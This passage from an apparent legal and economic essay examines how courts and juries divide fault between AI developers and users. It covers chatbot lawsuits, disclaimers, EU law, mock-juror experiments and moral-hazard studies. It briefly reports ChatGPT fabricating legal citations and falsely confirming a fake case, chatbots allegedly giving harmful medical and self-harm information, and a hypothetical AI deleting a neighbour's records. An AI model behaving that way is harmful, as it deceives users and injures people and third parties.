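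Both cases are now part of a coordinated group, which San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) formed from twelve lawsuits against OpenAI on 3 February. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order also put the Raines' case on hold, including any challenge to the complaint, until a new judge took over. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers in August and that Microsoft is now a defendant alongside OpenAI.

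By 1 December there were 33 lawsuits, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. No jury had heard *Raine*. The plaintiffs who asked for the cases to be coordinated expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in each one. A ruling on misuse could therefore affect every case, but the facts about each user's fault differ too much to be settled together.

### When the duty is to prevent self-harm

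Some courts refuse to count self-harm as the victim's fault. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient hospitalized after an overdose harmed herself again and survived with severe injuries. The doctors and nurses wanted the jury to weigh her fault against theirs. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this because the staff knew of the danger and had a duty to prevent exactly that act. Reducing their liability because of the act would weaken that duty in the situation it was meant to cover.

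The result also makes economic sense, since reducing the damages paid to a patient who can't respond to incentives would only make the hospital a little less careful.

Other courts have divided the loss in similar cases. In *Reeves v. Commissioner of Police* (1999), London police had failed to protect a prisoner they knew to be a suicide risk. The House of Lords held that his choice to kill himself did not relieve the police of liability, but it halved the damages because he was of sound mind. In *Hobart v. Shin* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the fault of a patient who was living at home, unless she was too ill to be capable of fault. So a defendant who had a duty to prevent self-harm cannot avoid liability by arguing that the victim alone caused the death, but a jury may still be able to assign the victim a share of the fault.

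*Cowan* applies only partly to a chatbot. The hospital had taken the patient into its care, knew her history, and could watch her and control her room. OpenAI can't do most of that. It can withhold information, end a conversation or contact someone, and it may know more about what a user is thinking than a nurse would.

The company can cite a case from its own state, *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had killed himself argued that his pastors should have sent him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty, partly because it feared discouraging people from offering help. But the pastors were accused of failing to refer him, whereas the Raines say ChatGPT supplied harmful information. A court could therefore follow *Nally* and still hold a developer liable for making matters worse.

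The case for applying *Cowan*'s rule is strongest when the developer's systems have repeatedly flagged a user's messages, especially if the user is a child. It is much weaker when an adult asks one ambiguous question. The rule doesn't directly help Wan, Scott Winters or Sam Nelson's parents, because Wan, Winters and Nelson weren't trying to die, and a jury could treat what they did as ordinary carelessness.

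New Jersey's Supreme Court had already used similar reasoning for some ordinary carelessness. In *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* (1979), it refused to reduce the damages of a factory worker hurt by a machine without a proper guard, because a worker told to use a machine has no real choice. Most chatbot users do have a choice. People who can't afford a doctor have less of one, but no court seems to have extended the rule to them.

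### Mushrooms, charts and chatbots

The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product matters because strict liability applies to products. If ChatGPT is a service, the families have to prove negligence. Under *Daly*, a jury would reduce their damages for the user's fault in either case.

Judges have faced the same question about printed advice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not liable. The court said that product liability covered the paper and binding, and that extending it to the ideas inside would discourage people from publishing. It also held that the publisher was not negligent, because it had no duty to check the accuracy of what it published.

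The same court had treated Jeppesen, which makes charts for pilots, much more strictly. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a plane had crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Every number on the chart was correct, but the top and side views of the approach appeared to have the same scale when one covered five times the distance of the other. The court accepted that this was a product defect. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a court in New York reached a similar result over a chart that showed a landing system the airport didn't have. *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a mistake in a government procedure.

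The judges in *Winter* compared a chart to a compass because both are technical tools that people use mechanically. They said a book about mushrooms is more like a book on how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

The distinction makes more sense as a judgment about who could have prevented the harm than as one about which publications are tools, since the mushroom pickers also used their book as a tool. A pilot descending through cloud can't get a second opinion, and Jeppesen specialised in a narrow range of facts that it could verify. The mushroom pickers could have asked an expert, and their publisher had bought finished copies of the book from another company. Checking every fact in every book it sold would have been very expensive.

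An AI developer falls between the two. Its model covers as many subjects as a publisher's whole list, but it also writes the answers, so the developer is closer to an author than to a book importer. A dated schedule for reducing a particular patient's medicine resembles a chart, because the user is meant to follow it step by step, while a general explanation of epilepsy resembles the encyclopedia. *Brocklesby* would count against a developer that blamed an error on its training data.

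*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known decision on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

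Plaintiffs have adapted to the distinction. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the large law firm K&L Gates, describes how they increasingly focus their complaints on guardrails, default settings and marketing so that a case doesn't look like a dispute over content. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) finds courts asking whether particular features work like the safety mechanisms of ordinary products, so they don't have to decide whether all software is a product.

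This approach suits *Raine* better than the lawsuits about medical advice, because memory and emotional tone are design features. If ChatGPT told Winters to rest at home when he needed a hospital, the most natural complaint is that the answer was wrong, which resembles the claim in *Winter*. His lawyers would do better to argue that the system failed to ask about warning signs or to respond to weeks of worsening symptoms. That wording also affects how his own fault looks, because a user can check an answer about dizziness with a doctor but can't check how the developer designed the system to respond to such questions.

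### Who has to double-check

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in 2022. It told him he could book straight away and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, as a page linked from the chatbot's answer made clear. Air Canada argued that he should have read that page and that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

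In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both of the airline's arguments and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another wasn't.

Air Canada could have found and corrected the contradiction between its chatbot and its website once for every customer. Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer with one click, which seems to make him the least-cost avoider, but a customer has reason to check only if he suspects a mistake. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned the airline's own policy, which nobody knows better than the airline. A ChatGPT user with a question about epilepsy knows that a neurologist is a better authority, so she has more reason to check than Moffatt had.

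California has since ruled out arguments like Air Canada's second one. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly allows the defendant to present evidence of other people's comparative fault, which could include the user's.

Judges have been far less forgiving of lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but he held them responsible for the accuracy of what they filed.

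In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which nearly all the quotations were fabricated. It refused to award anything to the opposing lawyers because they hadn't noticed the fabrications either, but their failure to check didn't excuse the lawyer who filed the brief.

A lawyer can check a citation in minutes in a database the firm already pays for, and knows how to read the results. The harm from a bad citation falls mainly on clients, opponents and the court, so without a fine the lawyer might have little reason to check. A patient, by contrast, is bad at checking and bears the injury personally. The cases against lawyers are therefore a poor guide to how careful a patient should be, but a fairly good one for a doctor who uses a chatbot to treat somebody else.

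Fines haven't ended invented citations. A worldwide database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than a thousand cases. But lawyers use AI much more than in 2023, so the count doesn't show whether the average lawyer has become more careful.

### The force of disclaimers and terms

A disclaimer can work as a contract or as a warning. As a contract, it is meant to take away the user's right to sue. American courts rarely enforce such terms against people whom a defective product has physically injured. California courts also tend to reject waivers of negligence for services people need. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required from a patient on admission. A court might well distinguish a free chatbot from a hospital, but the distinction weakens the more a developer promotes its product for health questions.

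The terms are even weaker against a minor. California lets people under 18 cancel most of their contracts, and if they die, their heirs or representatives can do so. OpenAI can still cite Adam Raine's lack of permission as a fact about how he used ChatGPT, but it may struggle to hold his parents to the terms he accepted.

A warning that an AI can make mistakes can help its developer in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings that would keep a reasonable reader from taking its output as fact. The journalist had not believed the statement. The case was about defamation, but a developer could use the same reasoning to argue that a user who had seen such warnings was unreasonable to rely on an AI's medical advice.

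That would give standing notices a great deal of legal weight, even though they barely seem to affect behaviour. If courts accepted it, a developer could shift fault to users with one line of text and spend nothing on making answers safer. Courts would do better to give a warning more weight the more specific and timely it is. A user who reads "Stopping this drug suddenly can cause fatal seizures" and stops anyway has knowingly taken that risk, unlike someone who scrolled past "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

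### New legislation

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's fault also contributed to the damage. The directive sets no formula or 50% threshold, so national courts will decide how much a user's failure to check the advice should reduce the company's liability.

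Several other provisions limit what a developer can blame on the user. A contract can't exclude liability under the directive, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Courts judge a product's safety by its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as lapses of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. OpenAI's arguments from its terms of use would therefore probably be weaker in Europe than in California. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

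But the directive may not cover bad advice in itself. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In *VI v. KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had recommended a horseradish poultice for rheumatic pain but printed hours instead of minutes for how long to leave it on. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will surely cite this ruling, and injured users will reply that a chatbot is software that generates its answers, and that the directive now explicitly covers software. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it would not cover money lost on a bad investment tip even if it covers advice.

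The Colorado legislature wrote relative fault into its 2026 AI law, SB 26-189, but the law covers only automated systems that companies use in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Someone who asks a chatbot about dizziness and then decides for himself to stay at home is not the subject of such a decision. The law is a model for dividing responsibility between the companies that build a system and those that use it, but it is little help in dividing responsibility between a developer and an individual user.

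Britain has no comparable statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a non-binding one on harm from AI, first as a draft in January 2026. Under the statement, an AI system has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on a person or company, and the ordinary law of negligence determines which. An English court can reduce a careless victim's damages by whatever share it considers just. A business can't use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, so disclaimers are about as weak there as under the directive.

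Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence should govern liability for harm from AI. For advice, one advantage is that negligence applies whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, so courts don't have to decide which it is. Negligence also gives users more reason to check answers, and developers less reason to refuse questions, than strict liability would.

The main objection to negligence is that it requires a court to judge care that only the developer can see. Lawsuits can partly fix this because, as Chambers notes, even a defendant that eventually wins may first have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments. But getting those documents and paying experts to interpret them could easily cost a plaintiff several hundred thousand dollars. Lawyers may be willing to advance that money for a family that has lost a child, but they won't for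 a tenant who has lost a $2,000 deposit to a bad answer. A developer that expects no lawsuits over small losses has little reason under a negligence rule to prevent them.

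## How juries divide fault between people and AI companies

When an American injury lawsuit reaches trial, a jury usually decides each side's percentage of the fault. Most cases end before trial, but lawyers settle them by guessing what a jury would decide. How jurors divide fault therefore affects what developers expect to pay and what injured users expect to recover. If juries consistently put too much fault on users, developers have less reason to make answers safer, and users have more reason to check them.

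Suppose a developer is strictly liable, juries reduce awards for the user's fault, and some users never check anything. In the worked example, the developer's precaution prevents $12 of harm per question for these users. A developer that expects to bear half of their losses will spend up to $6 on the precaution. If it expects to bear 40%, it will spend only up to $4.80, so it would skip a precaution that costs $5.50 even though the precaution would prevent more than twice that much harm.

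Under a negligence rule, the percentages of fault matter less, and bias does the most damage when it leads jurors to blame a careful party or excuse a careless one.

No jury seems to have divided fault over a chatbot's advice yet, so the evidence comes from mock jurors and from cases about other things, mostly cars.

### An experiment with mock jurors

In an experiment published in November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, for a total of 398 judgments. In one case, a scammer used a fake recording of a woman's voice to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In another, an AI reproduced passages from an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded. In a third, an AI meant to fix a slow website deleted a neighbour's business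 records. The fourth concerned a weight-loss plan. Every case involved a victim who lost $100,000, a user who instructed the AI, and the company that built and offered the AI. The user and the victim were different people, unlike in the lawsuits of 2026.

Participants first learned that fault requires carelessness that contributes to a foreseeable harm. They then divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. In the second phase, the researchers told them that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money and gave their final division.

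About 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% to 40% of judgments about the novel and the deleted records, where the AI itself had done damage, but in only about 10% of judgments about the weight-loss plan. Blaming the AI had little to do with thinking that AI systems can plan or feel.

### Where the AI's share goes

Three participants initially divided fault for the leaked novel in the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. The table shows what each did with the AI's 15% in the second phase.

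| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's whole share to the company. B scaled up the other three shares in proportion by dividing each by 0.85. C reduced the company's share and raised the other two.

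Nguyen and colleagues call the shift of blame to the victim or user "blame leakage" and measure it in two ways. The absolute measure compares each answer with A's, as if the company should take all the blame, and puts leakage at 8 percentage points for B and 25 for C. The proportional measure compares each answer with B's, so leakage is zero for B and about 17 points for C.

Of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) leaked by the absolute measure. The blame went only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, 26 of 95 judgments (27%) leaked. (The other two had put all the fault on the AI, which leaves nothing to scale up.)

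Which figure is more relevant depends on what a juror means by blaming an AI. If the juror means that better training would have prevented the bad answer, the fault belongs to the company, much as an employer answers for an employee's mistakes, and the 73% figure fits better. But a juror might think that the AI went wrong even though the company took due care. Negligence law wouldn't make the company pay for that part of the harm, which is residual loss. Proportional scaling also has a precedent, since American courts often use it to divide a bankrupt defendant's share among the remaining parties.

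Both figures may be too high because some participants may simply have changed their minds when they divided the fault again, and no comparison group divided it twice with the AI still on the list.

When the user is also the victim, as in Scott Winters's lawsuit, both kinds of leakage reduce the same person's award. If the author and the editor in the example were one person, with 45% of the fault in the first phase, proportional scaling alone would raise that share to 53%. The person would then recover nothing in a state that bars recovery at 50% or 51% fault. This is only an illustration, because jurors might assign one person less fault than they would assign two people combined.

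The participants were better at ranking the parties than at choosing percentages. When they judged that one party had a greater duty or ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time. When they judged two parties to be alike in these respects, they gave them shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. Randomly shuffled shares would have been that close 27% of the time. A developer with hundreds of lawsuits can expect these errors, unlike a consistent bias, to average out, but an injured user with only one case cannot.

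### The man who ignored a warning

Of the four cases, the weight-loss case is the closest to AI advice. A man with obesity asked a fit friend how to lose weight quickly. The friend consulted an AI, which produced a diet and warned that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor before following it. The friend passed on the diet with the warning and added his own suggestion to fast. The man knew he had a kidney condition but had never told his friend. He ignored the warning, followed both pieces of advice, and went into hospital with kidney damage.

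On average, participants put 64.3% of the fault on him, while the researchers had designed the case to suggest about 50%.

This result is a poor guide to how a jury would treat Bowen Wan's family, because Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case so that the company had not caused the harm. The man's doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe and had not harmed his kidneys, and medical tests showed that the fasting had. The harmful advice came from the friend, and the AI's warning was correct. The company was assigned no fault in 49 of 54 judgments, as the facts suggested it should be, though the paper gives this figure for only half of the sample. The 64.3% therefore mostly reflects how fault was divided between the man and his friend.

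The case suggests that jurors are hard on someone who ignores a specific warning about a condition he knows he has. But it can't show how much they blamed him for ignoring the warning and how much for hiding the condition from his friend. In a more useful experiment, the user would ask the AI directly and get a dangerous answer, and only half of the participants would see the warning.

Participants were harsher on some victims than the researchers had expected, but more lenient on a man who lost his business records after ignoring two emails about backups. They gave him 41.2% of the fault, compared with an intended 50%.

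### Drivers and automated cars

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, studied cases where a person and a machine both make a mistake. They asked 786 Americans about crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car, and the other was supposed to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

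When a person and a machine shared the driving and the main driver made a mistake that the second failed to correct, participants rated the person's blame at 73 to 78 out of 100 and the machine's at 53 to 57, whichever was the main driver. Two human drivers got about 74 each and two machines about 68 each, so a machine got less blame when it shared the car with a person. When only the second driver made a mistake, a machine got about as much blame (84) as a person (87). Participants considered the machines as competent as the people, so low expectations of machines don't explain the difference.

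If the ratings were treated as shares of fault, the machine's side would bear 41% to 44%, rather than half, when both made a mistake. That is close to the uneven split in the example of the $5.50 precaution. But participants rated each driver separately, and jurors who must make their percentages add up to 100 might answer differently.

Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little pressure on carmakers, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to supply it. But the difference they found disappeared when the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a later experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. They cite earlier research, too, in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were suspicious of injured people.

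Participants in the car experiments also gave some blame to people who had done nothing wrong. A passenger who had no part in driving a fully automated car got about 30 out of 100. In the economic models, a careful party bears no share of the fault. If real jurors give even careful users a small share, users who expect this gain less from being careful.

People may also judge drivers more harshly than chatbot users, because the law requires a driver to watch the road. But a driver may have only seconds to correct a machine's mistake, while a chatbot user often has days to call a doctor.

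### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, according to Electrek. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing at the roadside. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

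Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) describes the verdict as the first time Tesla was held partly liable for misuse of Autopilot.

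The split fits the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, since the jury blamed the person more when both had failed. But the percentages had a fairly small effect on what Tesla owed. Another ten points of fault would have cost it about $13 million, far less than the punitive damages. Jurors who blame the user most may still punish the company severely if they dislike how it behaved. In this case, they had heard that Tesla held crash data it had repeatedly denied having (Michigan Public, 2025). The percentages matter more for a developer that is merely careless, which is less likely to face punitive damages because they require worse conduct than ordinary negligence.

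The judge upheld the award in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. If the appeals court accepts that reasoning, blaming the user will both reduce the compensation a company owes and protect it from punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also filed a brief against the award, and its website still listed the appeal as pending in August.

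A chatbot user who sues over bad advice is more like McGee than like Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were bystanders. If McGee had been injured and a jury had assigned him the same 67% of the fault, he would have recovered a third of his losses under pure comparative negligence and nothing under either modified rule.

A single verdict is also weak evidence of what juries usually do. Many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle this one for $60 million.

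### Juries near the 50% line

Jurors who know that a plaintiff more than 50% at fault will get nothing may choose a lower percentage out of sympathy. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, looked for this effect in 823 jury trials from 2001 and 2005. They compared states that use the pure rule with states that use the 51% bar, where nearly all juries seem to have known about the bar.

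| Plaintiff's share of fault | Pure rule | 51% bar | Pure rule with fewer cases above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% of trials | 52.0% | 59.2% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% |
| 51–100% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Juries in states with the bar found the plaintiff mostly at fault about a third as often as juries in states without it. After adjusting for the type of case, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue estimated the difference at 21.5 percentage points.

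Some of this difference comes from which cases reach trial. A plaintiff who was clearly more than half to blame has little reason to go to trial in a state with the bar. When those cases disappear, the remaining cases become a larger percentage of the total. This can explain part of the larger proportion of findings at 40% to 50%, although Best and Donohue argue that it can't. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the pure-rule states lost enough cases above 50% to match the states with the bar, and nothing else changed. Findings of 40% to 49% would rise from 12.1% to 14.3% of the total, still well short of the actual 19.5% in the states with the bar. Jurors probably adjust their numbers to avoid the bar, but less often than the raw comparison suggests.

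The 51% bar may not save defendants money. If every claim were worth $100, plaintiffs would have recovered an average of $63.69 in the states with the bar and $60.81 in the others. The missing cases affect this comparison too, since many would have ended in small awards under the pure rule. Still, the bar won't necessarily protect a developer whenever a user was rather careless, and users have less to fear from it than its wording suggests.

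The mock jurors adjusted their numbers much less. In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule with a threshold, such as the 50% bar, and showed them what each answer would mean in dollars. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned rules without one. The researchers estimated that, across the four rules tested, learning about a threshold raised the chance of a finding on the side that favored the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 7.6 points.

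Many of those judgments were far from any threshold. In 27 of them, the participant first assigned the victim 50% to 70% of the fault and then learned of the 50% bar. In three of those 27, the participant lowered the victim's share below 50%. One participant lowered it from 50% to 49% and repeated the reasons already given for 50%. None of the participants whose answers crossed a threshold and who explained them mentioned the rule or the money.

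Both studies can be right. The mock jurors had already committed to a number, and the survey reminded them of it. Real jurors usually learn the rule before they agree on a number, so they can take it into account. They also discuss the case together and may have spent days in a courtroom with an injured person.

### Joint and several liability for AI

Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislatures apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm. They reason that jurors shift blame from the AI to its user, who usually has less money than the company. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

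Participant C's answer shows the proposal's effect. If the loss were $100,000 and the editor couldn't pay anything, the author would collect only the company's 30% share, or $30,000, under several liability, but could collect $75,000 from the company under joint and several liability. That would make up for the blame that moved to the editor, but not for the 15 points that moved to the author himself. If the company had been assigned the AI's whole share, as in A's answer, he could have collected $90,000.

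A common worry about joint and several liability is that sympathetic jurors will invent a little fault for a blameless company so that it has to pay for everyone. In the experiment, participants had given the company no fault in 58 judgments before they learned of the rule, and they then changed only two of these to give it some. This is reassuring, but the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an increase of seven percentage points. If jurors often invented fault, careful developers would pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the proposal could slow down small AI companies but think the added safety would be worth it.

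The proposal does nothing when blame moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI. It also does little for a user who follows a chatbot's advice and gets hurt, because she is the victim too. She could benefit if a second company, such as the maker of a health app, was at fault and couldn't pay. Otherwise, every point of blame that moves from the AI to her is deducted from her award.

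In a strict liability claim, a judge might help her more by telling jurors to treat a defect in the AI's answer as the company's responsibility. That instruction would be wrong in a negligence case, where the jury has to decide whether the company was careless. The experiment can't show whether the instruction would work, because the researchers told participants that the AI couldn't bear fault but didn't say who should answer for its mistakes.

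## Do people take less care when someone else pays?

When a jury puts more of the fault on a developer, the injured user gets more money, and in the worked example users who expect full compensation stop checking. Economists call this tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss *moral hazard*. Nobody seems to have tested whether it affects chatbot users. But economists have studied how people behaved after legislatures moved losses from one party to another on roads, in small aircraft, in workplaces and in banking.

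Most such laws change the behaviour of both sides. An employer who has to pay for injuries may fit more guards on machines while the workers become less careful, and the number of injuries reflects only the net effect. A good test of moral hazard has to separate the two responses.

### Drivers

In the late twentieth century most American states replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which let a careless driver recover part of a loss instead of nothing. White (1989), in *An Empirical Test of the Comparative and Contributory Negligence Rules*, modelled drivers who don't know whom they will collide with or which of them will be the victim. She tested the model on car accident cases and found that drivers had weaker incentives to take care under comparative negligence.

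White relied on juries' findings about how careful each driver had been, and those findings may have changed even if driving didn't. Jurors have a reputation for being lenient toward plaintiffs under contributory negligence. Suppose 30 out of 100 plaintiffs drove carelessly under both rules. If jurors excused ten of them under the old rule and none under the new one, careless driving would seem to rise by half, from 20 plaintiffs to 30. Shanley's *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* (1985) compared 675 car accident trials in San Francisco, about half of them under each rule, to see how awards changed. Trial records like these can't easily distinguish a change in driving from a change in juries.

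Deaths are a better measure, because they don't depend on a jury's opinion. Several economists have used them to study no-fault insurance, which 16 states had adopted by 1975. Under no-fault, each driver claims from their own insurer after a crash, whoever was to blame, and in most of these states can sue the other driver only if the injury is serious enough. Many of these states made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the effects of the two changes were hard to separate. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) therefore compared no-fault states with states that had only made insurance compulsory, using data from 1970 to 1998. They estimated that no-fault raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean at least 2,400 more deaths a year if it applied to the whole country.

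The estimate is fairly fragile. When the analysis covered only a four-year window around each law, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. Earlier studies also disagreed. According to Cohen and Dehejia, Landes found in 1982 that no-fault increased deaths, Zador and Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two other teams found no significant effect. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) tried to allow for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault. They estimated that no-fault raised the death rate by between 5.5% and 9.9%, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton.

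Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that deaths rise by 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Laws that made insurance compulsory cut that share by 2.4 points, which should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when they directly compared deaths with and without these laws, they found no clear increase. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, became more careful. In data from 1982 to 2006, *On the Road Again* found higher death rates where states required drivers to buy more cover, though this is only an association.

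Under a no-fault law, a driver is compensated for her own injuries even if she caused the crash, and she is spared from paying for many injuries to other people. Only the first effect resembles compensating a chatbot user. The second is more like excusing a developer from liability, so if it accounts for the extra deaths, the road studies support holding developers liable.

### Owners of old aeroplanes

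In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. The change immediately covered about two-thirds of the small aircraft in the country. The law is an unusually good test of moral hazard because manufacturers had designed these aircraft decades earlier and could do little to change them. Any effect on accidents would therefore have to come mainly from owners and pilots.

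In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared aircraft on either side of the age limit, before and after the law, and found that losing the right to sue reduced the yearly chance of an accident by about 11%, from 0.74% to 0.66%. They found almost the same reduction among aircraft that turned 18 in later years, and none when they pretended that Congress had acted in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. In the version published in 2012, they put the main effect at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

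Owners also retired old aircraft sooner, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about 67% from an already low level. To measure other precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators had blamed on the weather alone, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally. After the law, pilots of the exempt aircraft in these accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the aircraft inspected within the past year. On average, they had taken about five percentage points more of the recorded precautions, compared with a typical level of 57%.

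The main doubt is that only minor accidents became rarer in the 2008 version. These made up just 12% of all accidents, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to explain the overall fall, and Helland and Tabarrok thought an effect that large should not be taken literally. Some owners may have stopped reporting small accidents once there was nobody to sue. Their estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year is also doubtful, because it assumes that accidents of every severity fell by 11%. In the published version, by Tabarrok's account, both minor and major accidents fell when no mechanical failure was involved, which would make it more plausible that lives were saved.

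Aircraft owners were also unusually well informed. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law, although it took away their members' right to sue, because they worried that manufacturers were leaving the market. Helland and Tabarrok warn that consumers of less regulated products, with less safety information, might not respond the same way.

Liability can also increase risk without making anyone careless. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that small-aircraft manufacturers' liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of their new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old aircraft instead, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Others bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often. If liability made a well-tested chatbot expensive, some users might likewise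 switch to a worse one.

### Miners and factory workers

In the early twentieth century, an injured American worker usually had to prove that his employer had been negligent, and could lose the case if he had been careless himself. Many states then passed employers' liability laws, which weakened employers' defences. Later they introduced workers' compensation, which paid fixed benefits regardless of who was at fault.

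The economist Price Fishback studied deaths in coal mines in 23 states between 1903 and 1930. After allowing for safety regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes, he found that the death rate was about 20% higher under employers' liability laws and 28% higher under workers' compensation. Better reporting of deaths could explain some of the increase, but moral hazard is also a plausible explanation. Many miners were paid for each ton of coal they loaded, so a man who stopped to prop up the roof earned less that day. When the law promised him or his family compensation for an accident, he had less reason to give up those earnings.

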